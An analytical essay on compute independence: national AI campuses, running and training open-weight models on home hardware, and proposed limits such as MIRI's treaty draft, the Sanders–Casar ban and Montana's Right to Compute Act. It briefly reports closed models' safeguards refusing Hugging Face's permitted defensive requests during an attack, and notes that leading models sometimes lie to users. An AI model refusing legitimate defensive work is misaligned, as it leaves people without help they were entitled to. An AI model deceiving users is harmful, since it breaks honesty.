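The cost per useful hour rises quickly when part of the campus sits idle. Running 50,000 accelerators all year provides 438 million accelerator-hours at about $2.13 each. If customers use only 30% of them, each useful hour costs about $7.10. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Is AI sovereignty possible?* that sovereign projects may end up stranded or underused. This is a particular risk for a government that builds before finding users, because companies will usually choose a cheaper foreign cloud with better models unless they are required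 not to.

The hardware also becomes outdated quickly. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300. A country that filled its campus with B300s just before Rubin arrived would therefore get less than a fifth as much computing from each megawatt as a neighbour that waited for Rubin. It could replace the chips early, but that would raise the yearly cost considerably.

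The most serious objection is that a campus shifts a country's dependence from one American company to another. Owning the accelerators gives the country about five years before it badly needs new ones, which may be long enough to settle a dispute or wait for a new president. But the government knows it will need another American export licence to replace the chips, so it may give way to Washington long before they wear out.

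### Cheaper ways to get some independence

Countries can pool their money. Eighteen EU members have agreed to buy time on the gigafactories jointly, and Chatham House doubts that middle powers can meet their needs without sharing resources. If ten countries like the one in the example each paid for 100 megawatts, they could build a gigawatt campus together. They would have to agree beforehand on who gets the machines in an emergency, because the host country could seize the campus. Splitting the campus between several countries reduces this risk but makes it harder to use all the chips for one training run. Pooling also doesn't help with American export licences unless a member has something Washington needs, such as ASML's machines or South Korean memory.

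China has already tried stockpiling. Its companies collected more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the American ban in December 2024, enough for one to two million Huawei accelerators. Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026, about two years after the ban. China used the time to start building a domestic memory industry, but most countries have no such industry that could catch up, so they would do better to store spare parts. For the example campus, a 10% reserve of accelerators would cost $200 million and keep it at full capacity for longer, though the reserve would lose value while unused.

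Buying from several suppliers protects a country if one company goes bankrupt, raises its prices or falls behind. It offers little protection from US export controls, because Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm must all follow the same rules. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but it can't meet demand in China.

The most cost-effective choice for most countries is to own enough hardware to run open-weight models for essential services and rent the rest. A 10-megawatt site with about 17,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $420 million to build and $94 million a year to run, or 0.016% of the same country's GDP. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to serve over 800 million people a week. At that ratio, the site could serve about 16 million people a week, though far fewer if they used AI agents that work for hours at a time.

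A country that relies on open-weight models would be using models a few months behind the frontier. These are good enough for most work in a hospital or tax office, but less adequate for defending computer networks, because an attacker may have the newest model. The country would also depend on someone continuing to publish good weights, but Beijing has proposed export licences and American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open models.

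## What individuals can run and train on their own hardware

Individuals can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, which also makes sense for most countries on a larger scale. A good laptop can run a useful model privately. No model that a person can run at home matches the best ones available to the public, because the labs that make those don't release the weights. Training a competitive model from scratch on one person's hardware would take decades at least.

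### Whether a model fits in memory

A model's weights have to fit in memory that the processor can read quickly. The space they need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. Labs commonly publish weights at 16 bits, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes (GB). Quantization rounds the weights so that each needs fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 13.5 GB, and a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB.

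Quantized model files are somewhat larger than the number of weights multiplied by the nominal bits per weight, because the software also stores scaling factors and keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) tried a version of an Alibaba model that quantization had shrunk from 55.6 GB to 16.8 GB, or about 5 bits per weight. Rounding to 4 or 5 bits usually reduces accuracy a little, and the loss grows quickly below 4 bits.

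The machine also needs memory for the conversation. As a model generates text, the software saves intermediate results for every token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens in a typical model, 16 GB for 20,000 tokens, and another 2 GB for the software. With the 8,000-token allowance, a 24 GB graphics card can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 can hold one of about 40 billion.

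Some newer models need much less memory for long contexts. The engineer and blogger adlrocha explains in *In a quest to becoming AI-independent* that only 10 of the 40 layers in Qwen3.6 keep a full cache, so going from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens adds about 0.8 GB. This matters because models that reason before answering can write a great deal. Willison (2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B with a limit of 8,192 tokens and reports in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* that it used them all up on mundane problems.

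In a "dense" model like these, every weight is used for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. All the experts must still be in memory, because the next token may need different ones, but the processor reads far less data per token. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 550 GB of memory but reads only 27.5 GB per token.

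### What limits the speed

To produce a token, the processor has to read all the active weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The maximum speed is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. A machine that reads 800 GB a second can run a model with 16 GB of active weights at no more than 50 tokens a second.

Actual speeds are lower because the processor also has to read the cache. When Willison asked Qwen 3.8 27B to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it took 21 minutes to produce about 25,500 tokens, mostly reasoning, or about 20 a second. A wait that long is tolerable for an occasional question but tedious when running an agent, which may have to finish many such steps one after another. adlrocha finds that an agent feels instant at about 40 tokens a second and hardly usable at 5.

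Software also affects speed. Some models can guess several tokens ahead and then check the guesses in a single pass, which lets them exceed the simple ceiling on speed. But this takes extra memory, and Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that some programs couldn't fit the technique in memory on some of the machines tested.

A data centre can load a block of weights once and use it to compute the next token for dozens of customers, whereas a person at home loads it to compute a single token. This is the main reason renting a model is so cheap.

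### Three machines and their prices

The table uses adlrocha's prices from mid-2026, plus an assumed $3,000 for the rack's other parts. Prices have probably risen since. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in September that demand from data centres was making PCs with even modest memory and storage much more expensive, and that a material used to package advanced chips had risen in price by about 30%. The fourth column shows what each machine would cost after a 25% price increase.

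| Machine | Memory and bandwidth | Mid-2026 price | With a 25% rise | Model it can run | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop-class: AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ laptop chip in a small desktop case | 128 GB, 256 GB/s | About $3,000 | $3,750 | Qwen 3.8 27B, quantized to 17 GB | 15 |
| Workstation: one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 card | 96 GB, 1,700 GB/s | $7,500–10,800 | $9,400–13,500 | The same model, quantized or at full precision | 100 quantized, 31 at full precision |
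| Small rack: eight of the same cards | 768 GB, 1,700 GB/s per card | $59,000–83,000 | $74,000–104,000 | Amazon Ergo at 4 bits | 62 |

An Apple laptop with 128 GB costs more than the first machine but reads its memory faster. The workstation's extra cost pays mainly for speed and precision rather than a more capable model. The rack's maximum speed is for cards working in turn, each on its own share of the layers. The cards can run faster by working on each layer together, but then they have to exchange data constantly. According to adlrocha, eight of these cards are the practical limit for a home's electricity supply.

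Other hardware provides a lot of memory at a lower price. Eight used RTX 3090 cards provide 192 GB for $9,000 to $12,000, but they draw 1,500 watts even when capped at half power, and the owner has to assemble the machine. Huawei's Atlas cards provide 480 GB for about $10,000 and would also reduce the owner's dependence on American chips. But they are slow, much of the technical help is in Chinese, and importing them into the United States can be complicated.

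Even the rack can't hold the largest open models. Several Chinese models have reached 2 trillion parameters, and a model of that size needs 1,000 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. The research firm RedMonk considers Moonshot's Kimi K3 too big to run locally, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Someone who wants the best open-weight model will therefore probably have to rent hardware, and so depend again on a supplier who can refuse them.

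The models that fit on an individual's hardware are good. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 52 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the best score among 135 small open-weight models, whose median was 9. That score is from an older version of the index, so it can't be compared with Claude Fable 5.2's 65 on the current one. In data collected by Epoch AI, which used the same version for both models, the best model that fitted on a single gaming card in August 2025 scored 53 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69. For the rack, Raschka provides scores on a different index, with 323 for Ergo, 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Fable 5.2.

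### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. To meet that standard, the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If it had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months.

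By Raschka's more recent count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a model falls a day further behind every day until a better one replaces it. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one index in *Prediction* and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. He didn't believe this projection, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months.

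These figures probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can tune a model for a public test more easily than for one with secret questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60% of its index to tests with private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. But it warned that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may lower their scores. If the factor of two is right, Epoch AI's figure of four months would rise to nearly eight.

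The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry reached a similar figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI's 2025 study compared the best models that fitted on one gaming graphics card with frontier models. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months when people voted on which answer they preferred. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so 12.4 months is perhaps the safest estimate. Willison's impression of Qwen 3.8 27B, as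 quoted by Pedal Assist Coding, fits that estimate. He wrote that the model would have competed with the best proprietary ones a year earlier.

For long tasks the lag may be longer still. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and roughly matched closed models from the previous November to February on the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. His forecast implies that home hardware lags closed models by about two years, and it may be optimistic because Osman is an enthusiast for home hardware.

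Many buyers care more about whether a model is good enough than about how far it trails the leading ones. RedMonk thinks AI became far more useful with the leading closed models of November 2025, and that open models reached that level between April and July 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

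### If labs withhold models or stop publishing weights

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. If a lab keeps its best model for internal use, the measured lag can shrink while the real one grows. Withholding a model could also slow open models, because their developers couldn't distil it. Chinese labs deny relying heavily on distillation, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is struggling with tighter defences against it. The article also reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips.

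If Chinese labs had stopped publishing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro and its recent rivals, the best available model on 3 December might have been Ergo, which was 177 days behind. Losing China's future releases would therefore roughly double the lag at first, provided American companies kept publishing. If everyone stopped publishing, people could keep using the models they had, but on 3 December 2027 Kimi K3.1 Pro would be at least 458 days behind.

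Companies seem more likely to retreat gradually from releasing open models than to stop suddenly. Meta has moved from its open Llama models to closed ones, and Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor. According to @IT, the wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights has also been getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons. Open models are expensive to develop and seldom pay for themselves directly. Nvidia can publish them to sell chips and Alibaba to attract cloud customers, but a start-up like Moonshot has no such business to support its models.

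The retreat from open models may affect home users last. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under a licence that allows almost any use, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Companies have less reason to restrict small models, which bring them goodwill and take few customers from their best products.

### Training a model alone

A server with eight H100-class accelerators costs as much as a house in many places. If each accelerator sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the server does about 10^23 operations in a year (8 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7). Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, together with scores from its capabilities index, show that this is a small amount for training a model.

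| Model | Released | Operations used in training | Capability score | Time on the eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26, speculative | 147 | 5,000 years |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150 | 660 years |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 58 years |
| MPT-30B (MosaicML) | June 2023 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 100 | 2 years |

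The labs don't publish these figures for their newest models, which may well have used more compute than Grok 4. With all the compute it had at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have trained Grok 4 in just over eight days at the same speed per chip.

Better methods can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly a hundredth of the estimated compute. But its final training run would still take the owner 58 years, and that excludes the experiments Moonshot needed to work out how to do it. In two years, the owner could train a model the size of MPT-30B. Today's methods would make it better than the original, but it would probably still be worse than the Qwen model that anyone can download for free.

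Adapting an existing model is much easier. A method called LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, so the job can fit on a single high-end card. Training a 27-billion-parameter model this way on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 long books, takes about 6 × 27 billion × 10 million = 1.6 × 10^18 operations. A card that sustains 10^14 operations a second would finish in under five hours. This is enough to teach a model a firm's vocabulary or a particular writing style, but it won't close a year's gap in ability.

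### Pooling computers over the internet

Many people could in principle combine their hardware, but the main obstacle is communication. In ordinary training, the chips work on different pieces of the data and exchange their proposed changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at 4 bytes each, those changes take up 40 GB. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need 53 minutes to send them, while the chips may need only seconds to compute the step.

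The start-up Prime Intellect avoided much of this in late 2024 when it trained INTELLECT-1, a model of that size. Each site took 100 training steps on its own before sharing its changes, and sent them at 8 bits per number instead of 32, which together cut the traffic 400-fold. Up to 14 sites on three continents took part at a time. But each site was a server with eight H100 GPUs, so the contributors were companies and institutions with data-centre hardware. The method doesn't let a few thousand people with gaming PCs do the same.

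Gaming computers usually have too little memory to take part in training shared between sites, because training needs much more memory than inference. Common methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, partly to store the proposed changes and a running record of past ones. A model with ten billion parameters therefore needs 160 GB at every site that holds the whole model, and one with a trillion needs 16,000 GB. Splitting the model between sites solves the memory problem, but the sites then have to exchange data within every training step. A public project also has to detect participants who send useless or malicious updates.

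Pooled training runs have grown from a low base. INTELLECT-1 trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. Covenant-72B, a run open to anyone with suitable hardware, finished in early 2026. It trained 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations, an eightfold increase in about 16 months. OpenAI's total compute grew at a similar pace, so this limited evidence suggests that pooled runs are keeping up with the frontier labs but hardly gaining on them. Covenant-72B used about a twelfth of Kimi K2.5's compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's.

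Pooling works better for the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and its developers reward the successful attempts. Separate computers can generate these attempts with little communication, and each only has to run the model. In 2025, Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, starting from a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained. Nous Research, which developed its own way of compressing the traffic between computers, used its network to fine-tune a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Both projects relied on a Chinese company for the expensive initial training. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 on a conventional cluster of 512 chips, which suggests that even the leading advocate of training over the internet doesn't consider it the best way to make a good model.

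### Reasons to own the hardware

Privacy is the clearest benefit of running a model locally. A lawyer or doctor can use the model to summarise confidential files without sending them to anybody, provided the computer is secure. A hosting company may promise not to keep the files, but the customer usually has no way to check.

Owners also keep a model that nobody else can change or withdraw. The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June would not have affected someone running Qwen at home. Commercial services also change for business reasons. GitHub moved its Copilot coding assistant from flat subscriptions to charging by use, which adlrocha takes as a sign that companies have been selling AI cheaply to make people dependent on it. He compares local AI to home solar panels, which people bought for independence before they were the cheapest source of power. He has an interest in promoting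 local AI, because he hopes to build a ready-made home AI machine to fill what he sees as a gap in the market.

Local models sometimes perform tasks that hosted ones refuse. When attackers hit the AI platform Hugging Face, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT. It defended itself with an open GLM model instead. This also helps attackers. The AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the danger from released weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Governments may therefore want to restrict both the weights and the hardware.

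Osman (2026) argues instead that people should run models themselves to learn how instructions, settings and training change the answers, so that they trust a fluent chatbot less. He still uses hosted models and recommends them for difficult work. This is a good reason to try a local model, but people could learn much the same lesson on a borrowed computer or one rented for a weekend.

### What it costs and what it leaves unsolved

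Running a model at home is expensive mainly because the hardware sits idle. Suppose a $10,000 workstation lasts four years, produces 50 tokens a second, and draws 800 watts in use, with electricity at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour. A million tokens would cost about $2.30 if it ran constantly and about $20 if it ran two hours a day. Artificial Analysis gives a median price of $0.15 per million output tokens for comparable small open-weight models, so renting makes more sense for someone who only wants cheap tokens.

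Running models locally looks like better value for someone who already owns a suitable computer or has enough work to keep one running around the clock. adlrocha uses his 128 GB machine for email digests and meeting summaries, tasks that can run all night if necessary, and saves his subscriptions for difficult coding. He ran the machine non-stop for six months without noticing a change in his electricity bill.

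Ageing hardware is less of a problem for individuals than for a national data centre, because individuals aren't competing with frontier labs. Nvidia launched the RTX 3090 in 2020 at $1,499, and used ones still sold for $800 to $1,000 in mid-2026. Scarcity explains some of that price, but the card has also become more useful as small models have improved. Its 24 GB of memory can hold a quantized Qwen 3.8 27B. A model becomes outdated faster than the card because its training data contains nothing about later events, though the owner can connect it to a search engine for newer information.

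Like most countries, individuals who own their hardware still depend on others for new chips and models. If every supplier refused to deal with private customers, existing machines would keep working until something broke, probably for several years. That is enough independence for someone who needs steady help with documents or code, but it is of little use to anyone who needs the newest capabilities.

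Buying a machine makes sense for people with confidential work, unreliable access to hosted models, or enough jobs to keep it busy. Everyone else can get much of the protection by keeping copies of useful weights, which Osman also suggests. A 17 GB file fits on a cheap memory stick. Hardware will probably still be on sale next year, perhaps at a higher price, but a model that its makers have withdrawn may be hard to find.

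## Whether independent compute lies beyond a government's reach

A country that builds its own compute is less vulnerable to a foreign government, but its labs then depend on their own government. A person who buys a workstation doesn't have to depend on a cloud company but is still subject to the law.

### The lab on the state's cluster

Suppose a government owns its country's only large cluster and assigns time on it every quarter. A local lab gets 80% of its compute there and rents the rest abroad. The lab's terms of use forbid mass surveillance, and the interior ministry asks it to drop that restriction. If the lab refuses, the ministry can give its time on the cluster to someone else next quarter, perhaps a hospital with a good claim to it. The ministry doesn't need to call the lab a security risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A training run that would have taken 60 days on all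 the lab's compute will take 300 days on the remaining 20%.

Anthropic could hold out partly because it rented from several private companies, had other customers and could challenge a signed order in court. The lab in the example has much less to challenge, because companies seldom have a legal right to another quarter's access to public computing. The state could therefore direct the lab's operations without issuing an order. India's subsidy for Sarvam already gives officials a little of this power.

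A contract lasting several years would give a lab that uses a government's cluster an enforceable right to computing time, especially if an independent body allocated that time under published rules. A second supplier would also help, but in a small country that supplier is likely to be foreign. A lab may be able to refuse its government's demands because it can use an American cloud company that the government sees as a threat to the nation. Still, the country's voters can remove a ministry that misuses its cluster, but they have no vote over how the American government regulates the cloud company.

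A national cluster might not be safe from foreign governments either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, a limit that India's EKA-1 and South Korea's A.X K1 both exceeded. Countries that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and members could take further steps to disrupt a project they considered dangerous.

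### A limit of sixteen chips

MIRI's draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would look for existing clusters through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and move them into facilities where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Any training run above 10^22 operations would also need approval and monitoring.

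The table applies these limits to the home machines described earlier and to a server with eight H100s. The speeds are approximate ratings at 16-bit precision, and the training times assume that every machine works as efficiently as the server.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Share of the 16-chip limit | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop-class machine | 0.06 | 0.4% | 13 years | 1,300 years |
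| Workstation with one card | 0.5 | 3% | 19 months | 160 years |
| Small rack with eight cards | 4 | 25% | 10 weeks | 20 years |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 50% | 5 weeks | 10 years |

All four machines could stay where they are. Someone could own two of the servers but not three, since two together have exactly 16 H100s. The owner of the rack would need approval for a training run longer than about ten weeks. Adapting a 27-billion-parameter model to a firm's documents takes thousands of times less computing than such a run, and running a downloaded model isn't training.

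The result depends partly on what the limit measures. The rack has 768 GB of memory, 60% as much as sixteen H100s, so a limit on memory would come much closer to covering it than a limit on speed. Measured by memory, the laptop-class machine would also count as larger than the workstation, although it is far slower.

No government has adopted the draft, and MIRI accepts that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. A proposed American law would set a much higher threshold. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a plan to have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who don't comply. The small rack would take about 2,000 years to perform that many operations.

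### A ban based on what a model can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, takes a different approach. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so that version would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence.

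The part of the proposed ban that matters most to private owners is its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. No one would be allowed to "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with even one of these characteristics.

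Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw models the frontier labs already have. One trait the bill lists is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose new federal departments, but its reading of the text is hard to fault. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That may be true of a simple image classifier, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban on anything able to deceive people.

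No published account of this ban mentions a minimum amount of hardware. Whether using a model was legal would depend on whether it had any of the traits, regardless of whether it ran on a laptop or a rack. MIRI noted in late 2025 that leading models sometimes lied to their users, and the best models that fit on a home computer now roughly match the leading ones of a year ago. On a literal reading, many private machines may already hold a banned system, as may the memory sticks of people who copied a useful model in case its makers withdrew it.

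Individuals with no connection to an AI company could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could also order people to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system. Prosecutors would probably start with labs, and a court might interpret "deceive" narrowly, but a private owner would have to rely on their discretion. Exempting weights that are already public would remove most of the risk to individuals, but the sponsors might well refuse because it would also leave some dangerous models in circulation.

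The bill was still in committee in November. Casar now wants a "skinny" bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. That bill would affect hardly any home users if it applied only to organisations using AI to develop its successors, but it could raise the same problem as the original if it kept the word "possess".

### Tracking where chips are

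Location verification lets a chip prove roughly where it is. For example, the chip can answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification on exported advanced chips. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists a bipartisan bill on "verified exports" that went to the Senate banking committee on 30 April 2026.

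These bills are meant to stop smuggling, so they don't target domestic workstations. But a manufacturer might find it cheaper to put the feature in every chip than to make separate versions, and the government could later require domestic buyers to leave it on. The hardware for a national register would then exist before lawmakers had approved one.

Some tracking is already compulsory. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists conditions that the Trump administration imposed in January 2026, when it reopened sales of certain chips to China. Chipmakers must check who their customers are and make sure that those customers check their own customers. They must also certify how well buyers protect the chips, and an outside laboratory must confirm each chip's performance. The blog notes that hardly anybody complained. These conditions apply to exports,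 however, and don't require Americans to register their graphics cards.

### Why a fixed limit reaches more people

Few people can reach a limit of 16 H100-equivalents today, because that many chips cost $500,000. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, hardware at the limit would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten, roughly what a good workstation costs today. Data centres also sell their old servers, and some people run them at home. As prices fall, the same limit would come to restrict hobbyists as well as companies.

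MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. A legal cluster can therefore train a better model every year, and a government that wanted the same protection would have to keep lowering the limit. If the limit started at 16 H100-equivalents and was divided by three each year, it would fall to the level of the small rack after about 15 months, the workstation after just over three years and the laptop-class machine after about five. These times are for today's machines, and their faster replacements would reach the limit sooner.

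A ban based on a model's abilities doesn't need this kind of adjustment. The Sanders–Casar list would cover a home computer as soon as a model small enough to run on it showed one of the listed traits.

MIRI saw this problem. It doubts that anyone could monitor consumer computers and thinks that doing so would be wrong. The treaty would instead restrict research into better algorithms, by approaching the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do it. In effect, it would protect the privacy of home computers by limiting what researchers may study. If that failed, or if one discovery suddenly saved several years' worth of computing, governments would have to either accept a limit that no longer worked or extend it to home computers.

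### Could chip rules leave consumers alone?

Astral Codex Ten argues that governments could control independent compute. The blog defends Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Under the plan, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. Eventually, either government could halt the chips in any registered data centre. The blog compares this to the rules for drugs such as Xanax, which are a nuisance for factories and pharmacies but have not created a police state. It expects the rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent.

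Plan A does not need to restrict home computers now, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips. By its estimate, training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its present level, the plan suggests limiting production through tradable permits, redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI, or both. At current growth rates, consumer hardware would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

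To critics, this last part shows how limits spread, because a rule that exempts laptops for now comes with a plan for when they become powerful enough to matter. Redesigning the chips may not work well either. Graphics and AI rely on much of the same arithmetic, so a designer can slow AI training on a consumer chip but can't easily prevent it. A chip that blocked only dangerous jobs would have to detect them, and nobody has shown how it could do that without inspecting harmless jobs as well. Manufacturers would also build products just below any legal limit, and officials would be tempted to lower it.

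The defenders have the better argument about today's hardware, because a government worried about frontier training can learn nearly everything it needs from a few thousand buildings and has no reason to search homes. The critics' argument is stronger for the 2030s, particularly if small models become dangerous.

One possible compromise is to set the limit as a fraction of the largest clusters' computing power, so that it rises as they grow. Hobbyists would stay well below it indefinitely. But this wouldn't help anyone who fears a particular ability, such as designing a virus, because that ability would still reach home computers.

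Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search private machines for old models, but without new ones, the owners of those machines would fall further behind every year. A government can therefore take away much of the value of private compute without seizing or searching the computers.

### The right to compute

Montana has moved in the opposite direction. Its governor signed Senate Bill 212, the *Right to Compute Act*, on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). In the Act, the Montana Legislature (2025) found that the state constitution's protections for property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use computational resources. *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that favours such laws, calls the Act the first of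 its kind in the world.

Under Montana's act, any government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computers must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts call this kind of test strict scrutiny, and most restrictions that face it fail. The act protects a laptop and a rack equally. If Montana tried to ban home racks outright, it would have to show that no milder measure could protect the public, which would be very difficult today but easier if someone had recently used a home rack to shut down a hospital.

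Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the state can't achieve by less restrictive means. The act's examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. It also calls for a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. The examples aren't exhaustive, so a court could accept other interests.

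The act protects only "lawful purposes", which limits it more than these exceptions do. It gives no defence to someone who uses a computer to commit a crime. It also restrains only the government, so a chipmaker or lab can still refuse to sell to anyone in Montana. A future legislature could repeal it, unless the state's courts agree that the right comes from the constitution. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed similar protections.

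None of these laws can stop Congress, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, even if Congress doesn't mention the state law. The closest precedent is *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban home-grown marijuana that California allowed patients to use. Computers have a more obvious connection to interstate trade than a few plants do, since nearly all their parts come from out of state. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law, possessing a banned model would be a federal crime in Montana and no longer a lawful purpose. Owners could still argue that the ban violated their federal constitutional rights.

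A federal law meant to make AI rules uniform might leave Montana's act in place, because the act mainly stops the state from regulating and would seldom conflict with a federal law that did the same. One proposal for uniform rules is Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, whose title includes the aim of ending regulatory differences between states.

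A US state could make a practical difference in enforcement. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government can't order state officers to carry out a federal programme. Montana could therefore leave enforcement to federal agents, as many states have done with marijuana. Those agents could easily inspect five frontier labs, but they would struggle to check every home with a graphics card.
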